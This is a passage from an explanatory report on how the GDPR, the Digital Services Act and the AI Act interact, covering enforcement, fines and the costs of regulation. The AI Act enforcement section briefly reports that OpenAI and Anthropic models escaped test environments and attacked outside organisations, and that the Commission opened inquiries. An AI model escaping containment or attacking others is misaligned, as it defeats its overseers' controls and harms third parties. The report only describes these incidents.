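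The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning seems to apply to job rankings too. If employers routinely interview only the top ten, the network is probably making an automated decision about everyone else, but probably not if recruiters read all 150 applications and often depart from the ranking. Where it is making such a decision, it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Under the EDPB's guidelines on the DSA, showing someone particular content through a recommender system may also be an automated decision, especially when the consequences are serious.

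*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, settled much of what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

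The network might therefore have to tell the applicant that two more years of experience would have moved her up to 60th place. That is useful to her, but it wouldn't reveal that the tool ranks women lower. She would need data about other applicants to see that, but the GDPR gives her a right only to her own.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer to explain the part a listed high-risk system played in a decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The decision need not be fully automated, so the article covers a rejection by a recruiter who first considered the system's ranking of applicants.

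Article 86 covers more hiring decisions than the GDPR's provisions, but its explanations will probably be less detailed, because the employer must provide them and may know little about the tool beyond the network's instructions. Article 86 also gives the applicant no right to contest the decision or have a human review it. Her claim is therefore strongest under the GDPR, if she can show that employers rely heavily on the ranking. The network and the employers hold most of that evidence.

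### AI inside a very large platform

The DSA's risk assessment covers a very large platform's algorithms whether or not they count as high-risk under the AI Act. A professional network of this size, for example, would have to include its ranking tool, a chatbot that gives career advice and a filter that removes fake vacancies. The assessment has a separate purpose because of the scale at which these tools operate. A biased tool at one company may deny an applicant one job, but if thousands of employers use the same tool, it could keep the same people out of much of the labour market without any single employer noticing.

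The ranking probably also counts as a recommender system, because the DSA's definition covers automated systems that determine the order of information on a platform. The network would then have to publish the main ranking criteria and offer employers an option not based on profiling, such as ordering by date of application, though employers would not have to use it.

Graux and colleagues consider the overlap between risk management under the DSA and the AI Act "very narrow". Only providers have to carry out risk management under the AI Act, so a platform that uses another company's AI avoids the duplication. Most AI on large platforms, such as product search, is not high-risk. Graux and colleagues also doubt that a search engine becomes the provider of a general-purpose model just by displaying its answers. The invented network is one of the exceptions, because it built its own tool for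 a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks as the DSA requires is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding obligations, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The recital is not binding, and the presumption extends only to obligations that have a counterpart in the DSA. The AI Act's rules on representative training data and automatic logs have none, so a platform subject to those rules would still have to comply with them in full.

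The AI Act and the DSA divide responsibility for AI-generated content by stage. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce, while the DSA lists prominent labels on deceptive images, audio and video among the ways a very large platform can reduce its risks. The AI Act does not explicitly require anyone to moderate a model's output, but providers of the most powerful models must address systemic risks, which under recital 110 include the spread of illegal content. The DSA applies once a host stores the content. Graux and colleagues warn that the company that generates content and the company that hosts it might judge its legality differently.

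They also see a risk to hosting immunity. A platform that monitors its AI closely may come across illegal posts and lose its immunity because it now knows about them. They think Article 7 of the DSA probably protects the platform in this case but would like the AI Office or a court to confirm it. Article 7 doesn't protect a platform that finds an illegal post and leaves it up.

The DSA adds one check that the AI Act lacks. Approved researchers studying a systemic risk could ask the network for data on its rankings and test the rankings for discrimination. Under the AI Act, only a scientific panel that advises the AI Office can request information for such research, and only about general-purpose models.

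### The European Parliament's study

The Parliament's industry committee asked Graux and colleagues to study how the AI Act interacts with other digital laws and how the EU could improve that interaction while building a competitive AI industry. They compared the legal texts and reviewed academic and policy literature, but did not survey companies or measure costs. The AI Act was too new for anyone to evaluate its effects.

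They conclude that each law is well targeted, but that together the laws are burdensome and fragmented and lack a consistent logic. An AI company may have to work with several sets of legal roles and several authorities, each with its own priorities. On the GDPR, they find that the main problem is a build-up of misaligned duties rather than a lack of law.

The study says that the burdens "may affect" small companies and start-ups more acutely than multinationals, which can absorb the cost more easily. It is best known for a stronger version of this claim, that the burden falls hardest on small European firms, and MediaLaws' summary, *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, presents the uneven burden as an established finding. The claim is plausible, because reading a law costs about the same whatever a company's size. CERRE reaches a similar conclusion about the GDPR, whose compliance costs it describes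 as largely fixed. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft supported CERRE's project, but CERRE's warning that several of the proposed reforms could strengthen large incumbents hardly serves their interests.

In the example, the network can afford specialists for all three laws, and the bakery cannot. The study's most relevant proposal for the bakery is a block exemption, an idea from competition law. It would exempt deployers from some of their duties if they use a system in a standard way and take prescribed precautions. This would spare thousands of employers repeating the same work. But a use that looks standard on paper may be harmful in a particular workplace, so the precautions would have to be good.

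Other proposals need no new legislation. The EDPB and the AI Office could issue joint guidance and templates for DPIAs and FRIAs, and authorities could recognise each other's assessments. Platforms could get a single scheme for marking AI-generated content. In the medium term, legislators could simplify the test for high-risk systems and consider targeted exceptions, for example for language models trained on personal data. For the long term, Graux and colleagues imagine a small set of general digital laws with no separate AI Act, though they call this model naive for the near future.

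The industry committee asked how to reduce friction, which shaped these answers because a study with that aim will tend to treat a second assessment as a burden, even though it can sometimes reveal a problem the first one missed. Graux and colleagues recognise this when they warn that aligning the two impact assessments could obscure the distinct reasons for each. Shared templates avoid most of that danger because they save work without removing any questions. An exception to the GDPR for language models would go further, because it would change what people can demand.

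### Guidance from the EDPB and the Commission

The one set of guidelines that the EDPB and the Commission have issued together covers the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. They endorsed it in October 2025, according to IDPC's *DMA and GDPR* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The text was still a draft in May 2026, when the EDPB's chair mentioned it in a letter to the Commission (Talus, 2026). The EDPB alone wrote the guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR.

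Joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR are late. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, expected them in early 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the EDPS announced them for "later this year". In March an official said that the guidelines would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June Roccia wrote that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. In early December there was no sign of a published draft.

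Pažereckaitė told the Dublin conference that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may also allow an organisation to put a DPIA and a FRIA in one document, which would save the hospital some work. The network could learn from them how the authorities interpret the rule on bias detection, but only the Court of Justice can settle whether that rule satisfies Article 9 of the GDPR.

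## Which law prevails and who enforces it

A company that faces two conflicting duties needs to know which one prevails and which authority could fine it for following the wrong one. The GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act contain only short clauses on priority and divide enforcement among dozens of authorities.

### What "without prejudice" settles

The DSA applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR (Article 2(4)), and the AI Act has a similar clause (Article 2(7)), so duties under the GDPR remain in force. The AI Act's only exceptions are its rules on using sensitive data to check for bias and on reusing personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments.

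That is enough when one law merely permits what the other forbids. The company obeys the prohibition and breaks neither law.

When the newer law requires a company to use personal data, the GDPR should prevail on a literal reading, but that does not settle the matter. The GDPR itself accepts a legal obligation as a lawful ground for using the data, provided the law that creates the obligation is proportionate. The answer therefore depends on how precise the newer law is.

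Article 30 of the DSA requires an online marketplace to collect a trader's name, address, payment details and a copy of an identity document or its electronic equivalent before the trader can sell anything. The marketplace must keep this information for six months after the contract ends. Because the DSA specifies the data and the period, the marketplace can cite a clear obligation. Article 35 requires very large platforms to take "reasonable" measures against systemic risks but doesn't specify any data. A platform therefore can't easily show that the DSA required it to scan private messages for fraud, but if it doesn't scan them, it can't be sure it has done enough. Both duties remain valid under the "without prejudice" clause.

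A court would try to interpret each law so that the other still had some effect, and would turn to the Charter if that failed. A ruling can take years, and until then the company has to follow whichever authority acts first. Raffiotta (2025), in *Shaping Europe's Digital Future Through a Change of Perspective*, calls this "regulatory density without hierarchy" and argues that authorities and companies end up bargaining over the rules after the event. That is too pessimistic about precise duties like Article 30, but it describes Article 35 fairly well.

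### Who supervises whom

| | National authorities | EU-level body | Who leads on the largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection authorities | The EDPB, which can settle disputes between them with binding decisions | The authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment |
| DSA | Digital services coordinators | The European Board for Digital Services, which advises | The Commission |
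| AI Act | Market surveillance authorities | The AI Office, and a board of national representatives that advises | The AI Office, for general-purpose models |

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority. That authority investigates, drafts a decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board decides. This serves the market because a company doesn't have to answer to 27 regulators, but it makes people in every country depend on the lead authority's effort and budget.

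Under the GDPR, the lead authority for many technology companies is Ireland's. The DSA would have reproduced this concentration if it had copied the GDPR, since 17 of the 28 services on the European Commission's list of very large platforms and search engines come under the Irish coordinator, as of 6 November 2026. The legislators instead gave the Commission the main role in enforcement. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that Article 56(2) makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the systemic-risk duties. National coordinators can still enforce other duties against a very large platform if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same breach.

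The AI Act relies mostly on national product regulators, although the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a wider role. For high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, however, countries must entrust oversight to their data protection authority or an equally independent body. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also demand the documentation that providers must keep.

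### An enforcer that also makes industrial policy

Article 8(3) of the Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the Court of Justice interprets this requirement strictly. In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010), it held that German states had broken EU law by subjecting the authorities that supervised private companies to government scrutiny. The risk of political influence was enough, even without proof that a minister had interfered, because an authority that expects interference may adjust its decisions in advance.

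National DSA coordinators have a similar guarantee of independence, but the Commission does not. De Streel and Meyers (2025) point out in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* that EU law shields national regulators from both companies and politics, while the Commission is independent of national governments but not of the European Parliament. They also cite a 2022 speech in which Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, said that Article 8 prevented the Commission from having the enforcement powers over data protection that it has under the DSA.

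The Commission has other jobs that could influence its decisions as a regulator. According to a Commission progress report, the priorities of Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, include both "boosting Artificial Intelligence application and innovation" and effective enforcement of the DSA. Her colleagues negotiate the EU's trade agreements. A commissioner might hesitate to fine a company whose investment Europe wants, or whose government is threatening tariffs. De Streel and Meyers add that this overlap of roles may encourage foreign governments to try to negotiate over how the EU applies its digital laws.

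In reply to a Parliamentary question, Virkkunen (2025) defended the Commission's record, writing that it had taken "swift and decisive action" and was pursuing its open investigations as a priority. This addresses the charge of inactivity but not the structural objection. A better defence is that the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and that companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. But judicial review is a weak check on leniency, because a company is unlikely to sue when the Commission decides not to fine it.

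Public scrutiny could make up for some of this, but the Commission has been less open than it could be. It cited a general presumption against disclosure and declined to assess whether it could release X's report on its own risks. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, disagreed because the DSA provides for such reports to be published eventually.

De Streel and Meyers propose separate teams within the Commission or, more radically, a separate regulatory authority. They concede that reorganisation would take time and could make policy less coherent. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which the Commission supervises, supported their project, but a regulator with no trade deals to protect would not obviously be more lenient with them. Separate teams would help only a little if the same commissioners still approved every fine.

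### When one authority has to apply another's law

In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from requiring users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites. The authority found that Facebook had abused its dominant position, partly because its terms violated the GDPR. Meta replied that only data protection authorities could decide whether the terms violated the GDPR.

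The Court of Justice ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) in July 2023 that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. Access to personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, so excluding the GDPR would ignore how those companies compete. But the authority had to respect the duty of sincere cooperation, a treaty principle that obliges EU and national bodies to assist one another. The Court set out what that requires:

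- If a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct, the competition authority cannot depart from that ruling, though it may draw its own conclusions under competition law.
- If it is unsure what the ruling covers, if the other authority is still investigating, or if nobody has investigated yet, it must consult the data protection authority.
- The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. If it does not reply or does not object, the competition authority may proceed.

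The Bundeskartellamt had contacted German data protection authorities and Ireland's, and none had objected.

The judgment concerned competition law, but the duty it relied on comes from the treaties and also applies to the DSA and the AI Act. If the Commission examines whether a recommendation algorithm harms privacy, it should not contradict any decision the lead data protection authority has made about that algorithm. The procedure works best when that authority has already made a decision. If its investigation has been open for six years, the Court's test leaves unclear how long the other authority must wait.

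Authorities that cooperate can still each impose fines. Article 50 of the Charter forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and it covers administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal. The leading case is *bpost* (C-117/20) from 2022. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the national postal company €2.3 million over its discounts. Before a court annulled that decision, the competition authority fined the company about €37 million over the same discounts.

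The Court held that the test is whether the facts are identical, regardless of whether the two laws have different aims. Even if the facts are identical, a second set of proceedings can be lawful if it satisfies the proportionality test in Article 52(1). Clear rules must make the second proceedings predictable, the authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties must match the seriousness of the conduct.

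This gives a platform only modest protection against being fined twice. A data protection authority could fine it for profiling teenagers without a lawful ground, and the Commission could fine it for never assessing how the same profiling affected their health. The Commission would argue that the missing assessment is a separate fact, and it might well be right. Article 99 of the AI Act at least requires authorities to take account of fines already imposed on the company under other laws for the same activity.

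### The GDPR: large fines, slow cases

In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record at the time, for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. Two years later it fined TikTok €530 million, mainly over transfers to China.

The Meta case also shows why people complain about delay. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, first complained about Facebook's transfers in 2013, ten years before the fine. The Irish authority had not proposed a fine, but authorities in other countries objected and the EDPB ordered it to impose one. The dispute procedure corrected the lead authority, but only after a very long investigation. Independence protects a regulator from pressure to go easy on a company, but it doesn't ensure that the regulator acts quickly or strictly.

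Some delay comes from national procedure. The GDPR harmonised people's rights but mostly left each country to decide how an authority handles a complaint, when it hears the parties and what it shows them. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, adopted in November 2025, sets common rules for cross-border cases. The lead authority normally has 15 months to produce a draft decision, plus up to 12 more in complex cases. Under a simplified procedure, it has 12 months. Complainants and companies also get clearer rights to be heard. The rules apply from April 2027. They should help with slow investigations, but the deadline for a draft does not cover a later dispute at the EDPB or an appeal in court, and either can add years.

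### The DSA: three fines

The Commission imposed its first DSA fine in December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms had to start complying. Two more followed within eight months. The dates of the fines come from the Commission's list.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | From findings to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | 17 months |
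| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | 10 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | 13 months |

All three together come to €870 million, less than Meta's single GDPR fine.

On 16 February 2026, X's companies and Elon Musk brought three cases against the decision to fine X for misleading badges and poor transparency, according to heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The judgments should show how closely the EU's judges will check the Commission's reasoning and its calculation of fines.

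X also had to fix the problems. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's commitments, which include a better search function for its advertising archive, free access to public data for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid those researchers to collect public data automatically. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient overall, chiefly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it in July after clarifying several points. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit, so it is too early to tell whether the Board was right.

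The two later fines relied more on the DSA's vaguer duties. Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that the Commission fined the company for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Temu's breach also concerned illegal goods. Its action plan includes a new risk analysis with "reliable metrics", according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The Commission can therefore enforce the systemic-risk duties, at least where it can count illegal products such as dangerous toys or fake handbags. None of the three fines was mainly about privacy, free expression or discrimination, which are much harder to measure.

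The proceedings against TikTok are the more demanding test. In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that the app's design is addictive. No article of the DSA bans addictive design as such, so the Commission treats it as a systemic risk to users' well-being. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's concern that endless scrolling, which keeps rewarding users with new videos, can put them on "autopilot". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

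The Commission issued further findings in July and on 6 November. The November findings concern "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or weight loss is shown more and more of them. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to users' stated preferences (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). An official told journalists that the case was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). If these findings are upheld, the DSA will have been enforced against something much more valuable to platforms than an advertising archive. But TikTok can still respond, and the addictive-design case has gone ten months without a final decision.

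Some cases end without a fine because the company makes binding commitments. TikTok ran a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. It suspended the scheme in April 2024, two days after the Commission announced that it intended to halt it, and made the withdrawal binding in August. The Commission also accepted Meta's commitment to make it easier to report illegal content and to appeal against moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Commitments can help users sooner than a fine that a company contests for years, but they produce no ruling on what the law requires.

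### The AI Act: new powers, first inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine the providers. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers.

The Commission's first known inquiries concern incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

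Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. The answer may depend largely on whether the models, or versions of them, were already on sale. If they were not, the exemption leaves a serious gap, since a model can do harm before anyone sells it.

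The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August, so it now supervises OpenAI under a second law. Data protection authorities remain responsible for overseeing the personal data in OpenAI's training material and its users' conversations.

### Pressure from Washington

US officials argue that the EU's digital laws discriminate against American companies and censor speech. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules and fines aimed at US technology companies. In August he repeated the threat and also threatened to restrict chip exports. After the fine on X, the United States imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The Commission has maintained throughout that its digital laws are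 not negotiable.

The charge that the DSA discriminates against American companies is weak. Nearly half of the companies with very large platforms or search engines are not American, according to a count by the law professor Steve Peers (2026), and the two largest DSA fines went to Chinese-owned marketplaces. The charge of censorship doesn't fit the X decision either, because the decision did not require the company to remove any posts.

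It is harder to tell whether the pressure has worked. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, attributes the slow pace of enforcement partly to the complexity of the law and partly to the political climate, especially the trade negotiations and the war in Ukraine. The dates give the political explanation some support. X was fined 17 months after its preliminary findings, a longer wait than either Chinese-owned company had, and most of that time fell in 2025, when the EU was negotiating over tariffs. X also received the smallest fine, and the Commission accepted its action plan against the Board's advice. Meta has faced preliminary findings since October 2025 but has not been fined under the DSA.

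Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. X's case was the first to reach a decision, so the Commission had no precedent to follow. Bellissens (2026) notes in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the amount of a fine depends on the gravity, duration and impact of the breach. A poor advertising archive is less dangerous than a faulty electric heater. Chinese-owned TikTok has waited for a decision on addictive design since proceedings began in February 2024, longer than X's whole case took.

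The pressure did not stop enforcement. The Commission chose an American company, X, for its first fine, although the decision risked reviving the dispute with Washington, as Chan wrote that day in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). In *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that often criticises the Commission, credited it with acting despite political pressure. A month after the US entry bans, the Commission opened another investigation into X, covering its chatbot Grok. In 2026 it also designated four more American services and issued three sets of preliminary findings against Meta.

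On this evidence, US pressure probably delayed the decision on X and may have made the Commission more willing to settle, but it did not exempt American companies. The latest findings against Meta should reveal more about the effect of this pressure. On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, millions of which had been viewed billions of times in the EU (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta is far richer than X, and the harm is financial and fairly easy to count, so a long delay or a token fine would be hard to explain on legal grounds.

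## What rights rules cost and what they bring

Like American officials, many European companies and politicians want the EU to loosen its digital laws. They believe that rules made to protect people's rights have held back European technology. If they are right, this protection slows Europe's growth, and legislators have a reason to give some of it up. If the rules have done little harm to the technology sector, or Europe lags for other reasons, weakening rights would bring little economic benefit.

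### Draghi's diagnosis

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, gave the best-known account of Europe's lag in *The future of European competitiveness*, a 2024 report that the Commission's president had requested. He traces most of the productivity gap with the United States to technology. Outside the industries that make computers and provide information and communication services, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the EU between 2000 and 2019. He considers the real difference close to zero.

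Draghi's main explanation is that European industry has changed too little. Carmakers still lead corporate research spending in Europe, while software and digital companies have overtaken them in the United States. Young European companies also struggle to expand across 27 national markets, so they have less use for large investments. Funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that grew to be worth over a billion dollars, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

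Draghi treats regulation as one cause among several. He counts around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, and objects to laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent harm that may never occur. He concludes that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply.

Much of his complaint about the GDPR concerns national differences. The GDPR lets countries set their own rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. A more uniform law would deal with this problem without reducing anyone's rights, but national governments resisted further harmonisation in December 2023.

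Draghi's figures on the burden of regulation are weaker than his diagnosis. He contrasts about 13,000 EU acts passed between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions at the US federal level. Only 515 of the EU acts went through the ordinary legislative procedure. More than half are delegated and implementing acts, which resemble the rules American agencies issue. The US total appears to leave out those agency rules.

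He also puts the cost of complying with the GDPR at up to €10 million for a large organisation. That figure comes from a survey in which 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million, so it is the top of a range of planned spending, and the survey gave it in pounds rather than euros. Other estimates in the same footnote come to about €1.3 million per company.

In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech he gave a year after the report, Draghi (2025) went further and called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR itself and the national rules added to it. He said the regulation had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU companies compared with American ones. He also complained that uncertainty about training AI on public web data was delaying its use in Europe, and he wanted to pause the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The Commission's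 own 2024 evaluation of the GDPR had identified problems but not called for large-scale reform, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Draghi Dilemma*.

### What the GDPR did to companies' costs

Draghi's 20% matches an early estimate by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, who have since revised it to 22.4%. These economists studied 37,304 companies that rented storage and computing power from one large cloud provider. They compared companies that used only European data centres with similar ones that used only American centres. The two groups had followed parallel trends until the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Two years later, the European companies stored 25.7% less data than the American ones and did 15.4% less computing. The European companies may simply have added data more slowly, rather than deleting what they had.

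Demirer and colleagues estimate the cost of this change by treating the GDPR as a hidden surcharge on data. For each European company, they predict how much data it would store per hour of computing from the prices it pays, its earlier habits and the American trend, then calculate the surcharge that would explain any shortfall. The surcharge averages 22.4%. It is 28.6% for the smallest fifth of companies and about 14% for the largest fifth.

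A large surcharge on data leads to a much smaller rise in total costs:

| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Share of data and computing in production costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in total production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Data makes up only 23% of what companies spend on data and computing, and most companies spend far more on staff, buildings and materials than on either. For a software company, a 5.3% increase in 11.8% of its costs raises its total costs by about 0.6%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an extra cost of €18.1 billion a year across the three industries.

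In an earlier abstract, Demirer and colleagues estimated that the cost of data rose by 20% and total production costs by 0.1–0.5%. Draghi cited the 20% figure in his speech but left out the rise in total production costs. A footnote in his 2024 report is more misleading, because it gives a "cost increase" of up to 24% for software companies without explaining that this refers to the cost of data.

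The study could understate the total burden because it leaves out multinational companies, fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary, and products that companies never developed. It could also overstate the surcharge, because the GDPR requires controllers to hold no more data than they need. If a company deletes customer records it never used, the deletion appears in the model as a rise in the cost of data. Demirer and colleagues accept that the GDPR may have ended some wasteful practices.

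Studies of profits seem to show a much larger effect. Amazon reports an average fall of 8% at companies exposed to the GDPR, citing a review of the evidence by Decarolis and Firullo, in *Unlocking Growth*. This result is closer to the cost estimate than it looks, because a small percentage rise in costs can cause a much larger percentage fall in profit. A software company that spends €92 for every €100 of sales makes €8 in profit. If its costs rise by 0.62% and it cannot raise its prices, it loses 57 cents, or about 7% of that profit. A manufacturer with the same margin would lose less than 1%. The cost can therefore matter a good deal to a small software company even if it hardly affects the economy as a whole.

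### Apps, websites and investors

The most dramatic claim about the GDPR is that it reduced the supply of mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%. Because it is hard to predict which apps will succeed, those never launched probably included future hits as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

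Kollnig and Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), dispute that the GDPR caused the fall in apps on Google's store. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that developers had not updated for newer versions of Android, its first purge on that scale in ten years. About 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's App Store, whose developers also had to comply with the GDPR, had no comparable drop, losing about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters after a similar earlier decline.

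This is a serious objection, because Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps to compare with and dismissed Google's policy changes as too early or too late to explain the fall. Apple's store isn't a perfect comparison either, because Apple charged developers a yearly fee and had always removed outdated apps, which left fewer abandoned ones to lose.

Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers gives a better idea of the GDPR's own effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The GDPR probably drove out some apps, but the evidence does not support blaming it for the loss of a third of them. Some writers still cite the figures without mentioning the objection. Silicon Continent, for example, lists the halving of new apps among the GDPR's effects.

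The evidence on websites is more consistent. Goldberg and colleagues found that page views and online sales recorded through Adobe's software fell by 12% after the GDPR took effect, according to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). Some of this drop may be missing data, because such software can miss visitors who refuse tracking. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that losses were greatest at smaller sites and those people visit for fun, and that they grew as authorities began to enforce the law. It attributes the lasting losses mainly to sites' reduced ability to find new visitors through personal data, and to people's greater awareness of privacy, rather than to annoying consent banners.

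Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that investment in EU technology start-ups fell after the GDPR took effect, compared with investment elsewhere. Their paper covers only the short run, so it doesn't show whether investors left for good or were waiting to see how authorities would apply the law. But Zhuo and others, cited by Demirer and colleagues, detected no short-term change in internet infrastructure.

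The GDPR also seems to have strengthened some of the companies whose power it was supposed to limit. Demirer and colleagues cite two studies, by Peukert and others and by Johnson and others, which found that the advertising sector had become more concentrated. One likely reason is that websites trying to reduce their legal risk drop small, unfamiliar advertising partners before they drop Google. But Janßen and colleagues note that some of the research found websites reduced their use of outside technology only temporarily.

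These results all come from the GDPR's early years. The app data end in October 2019, and Demirer and colleagues' main comparison ends in March 2020, although they revised their paper in February 2026. During this period, companies were writing new policies and guessing how courts would interpret the law. Some of those costs will have fallen since, but disputes about AI training data have added new ones that the studies could not measure.

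There is hardly any comparable evidence on the DSA or the AI Act. The DSA's heaviest duties fall on so few companies that it is difficult to find similar companies to compare them with. The AI Act's high-risk rules have not started to apply, so any figure for their cost is a forecast. *The Executive Brief* (2025), from the technology companies' association DIGITALEUROPE, cites an annual cost of €3.3 billion for the AI Act if a tenth of AI products fall under it. That estimate comes from a 2021 study, written before legislators settled the Act's final text. The brief's largest figure, about €60 billion a year, is for two cybersecurity laws, not for any of the three laws covered here.

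### What people gain

None of these cost estimates subtracts the value of better privacy. Demirer and colleagues say they are "completely agnostic" about what consumers gain from it and stress that their analysis is only partial. Draghi concedes in his report that the benefits of regulation for society and individuals are harder to quantify and "hardly considered in net cost assessments".

The benefits of rights rules are hard to measure because many of them are prevented harms. A company that never collected its customers' health data cannot leak it, but no database records prevented leaks. Other benefits, such as the right to correct a credit file, have no market price.

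One way around this is to ask how large the benefit would have to be. Demirer and colleagues based their €18.1 billion on the economy of the euro area, which has about 340 million residents, so the cost is a little over €50 a year per resident. The GDPR would be worth that if people valued its protection at more than this amount on average. The threshold would be higher if it included fixed costs and lost innovation. Many people might not pay €50 a year for rights they never use, but an average can obscure how much the protection matters to a few people with a great deal at stake, such as the woman in the *Russmedia* case.

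Some studies measure whether companies collect less data, which is a step towards measuring the benefit. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Other researchers they cite found that apps asked for somewhat fewer privacy-sensitive permissions and that websites used fewer outside services. These changes reduce people's exposure, but they don't show how much harm people avoided.

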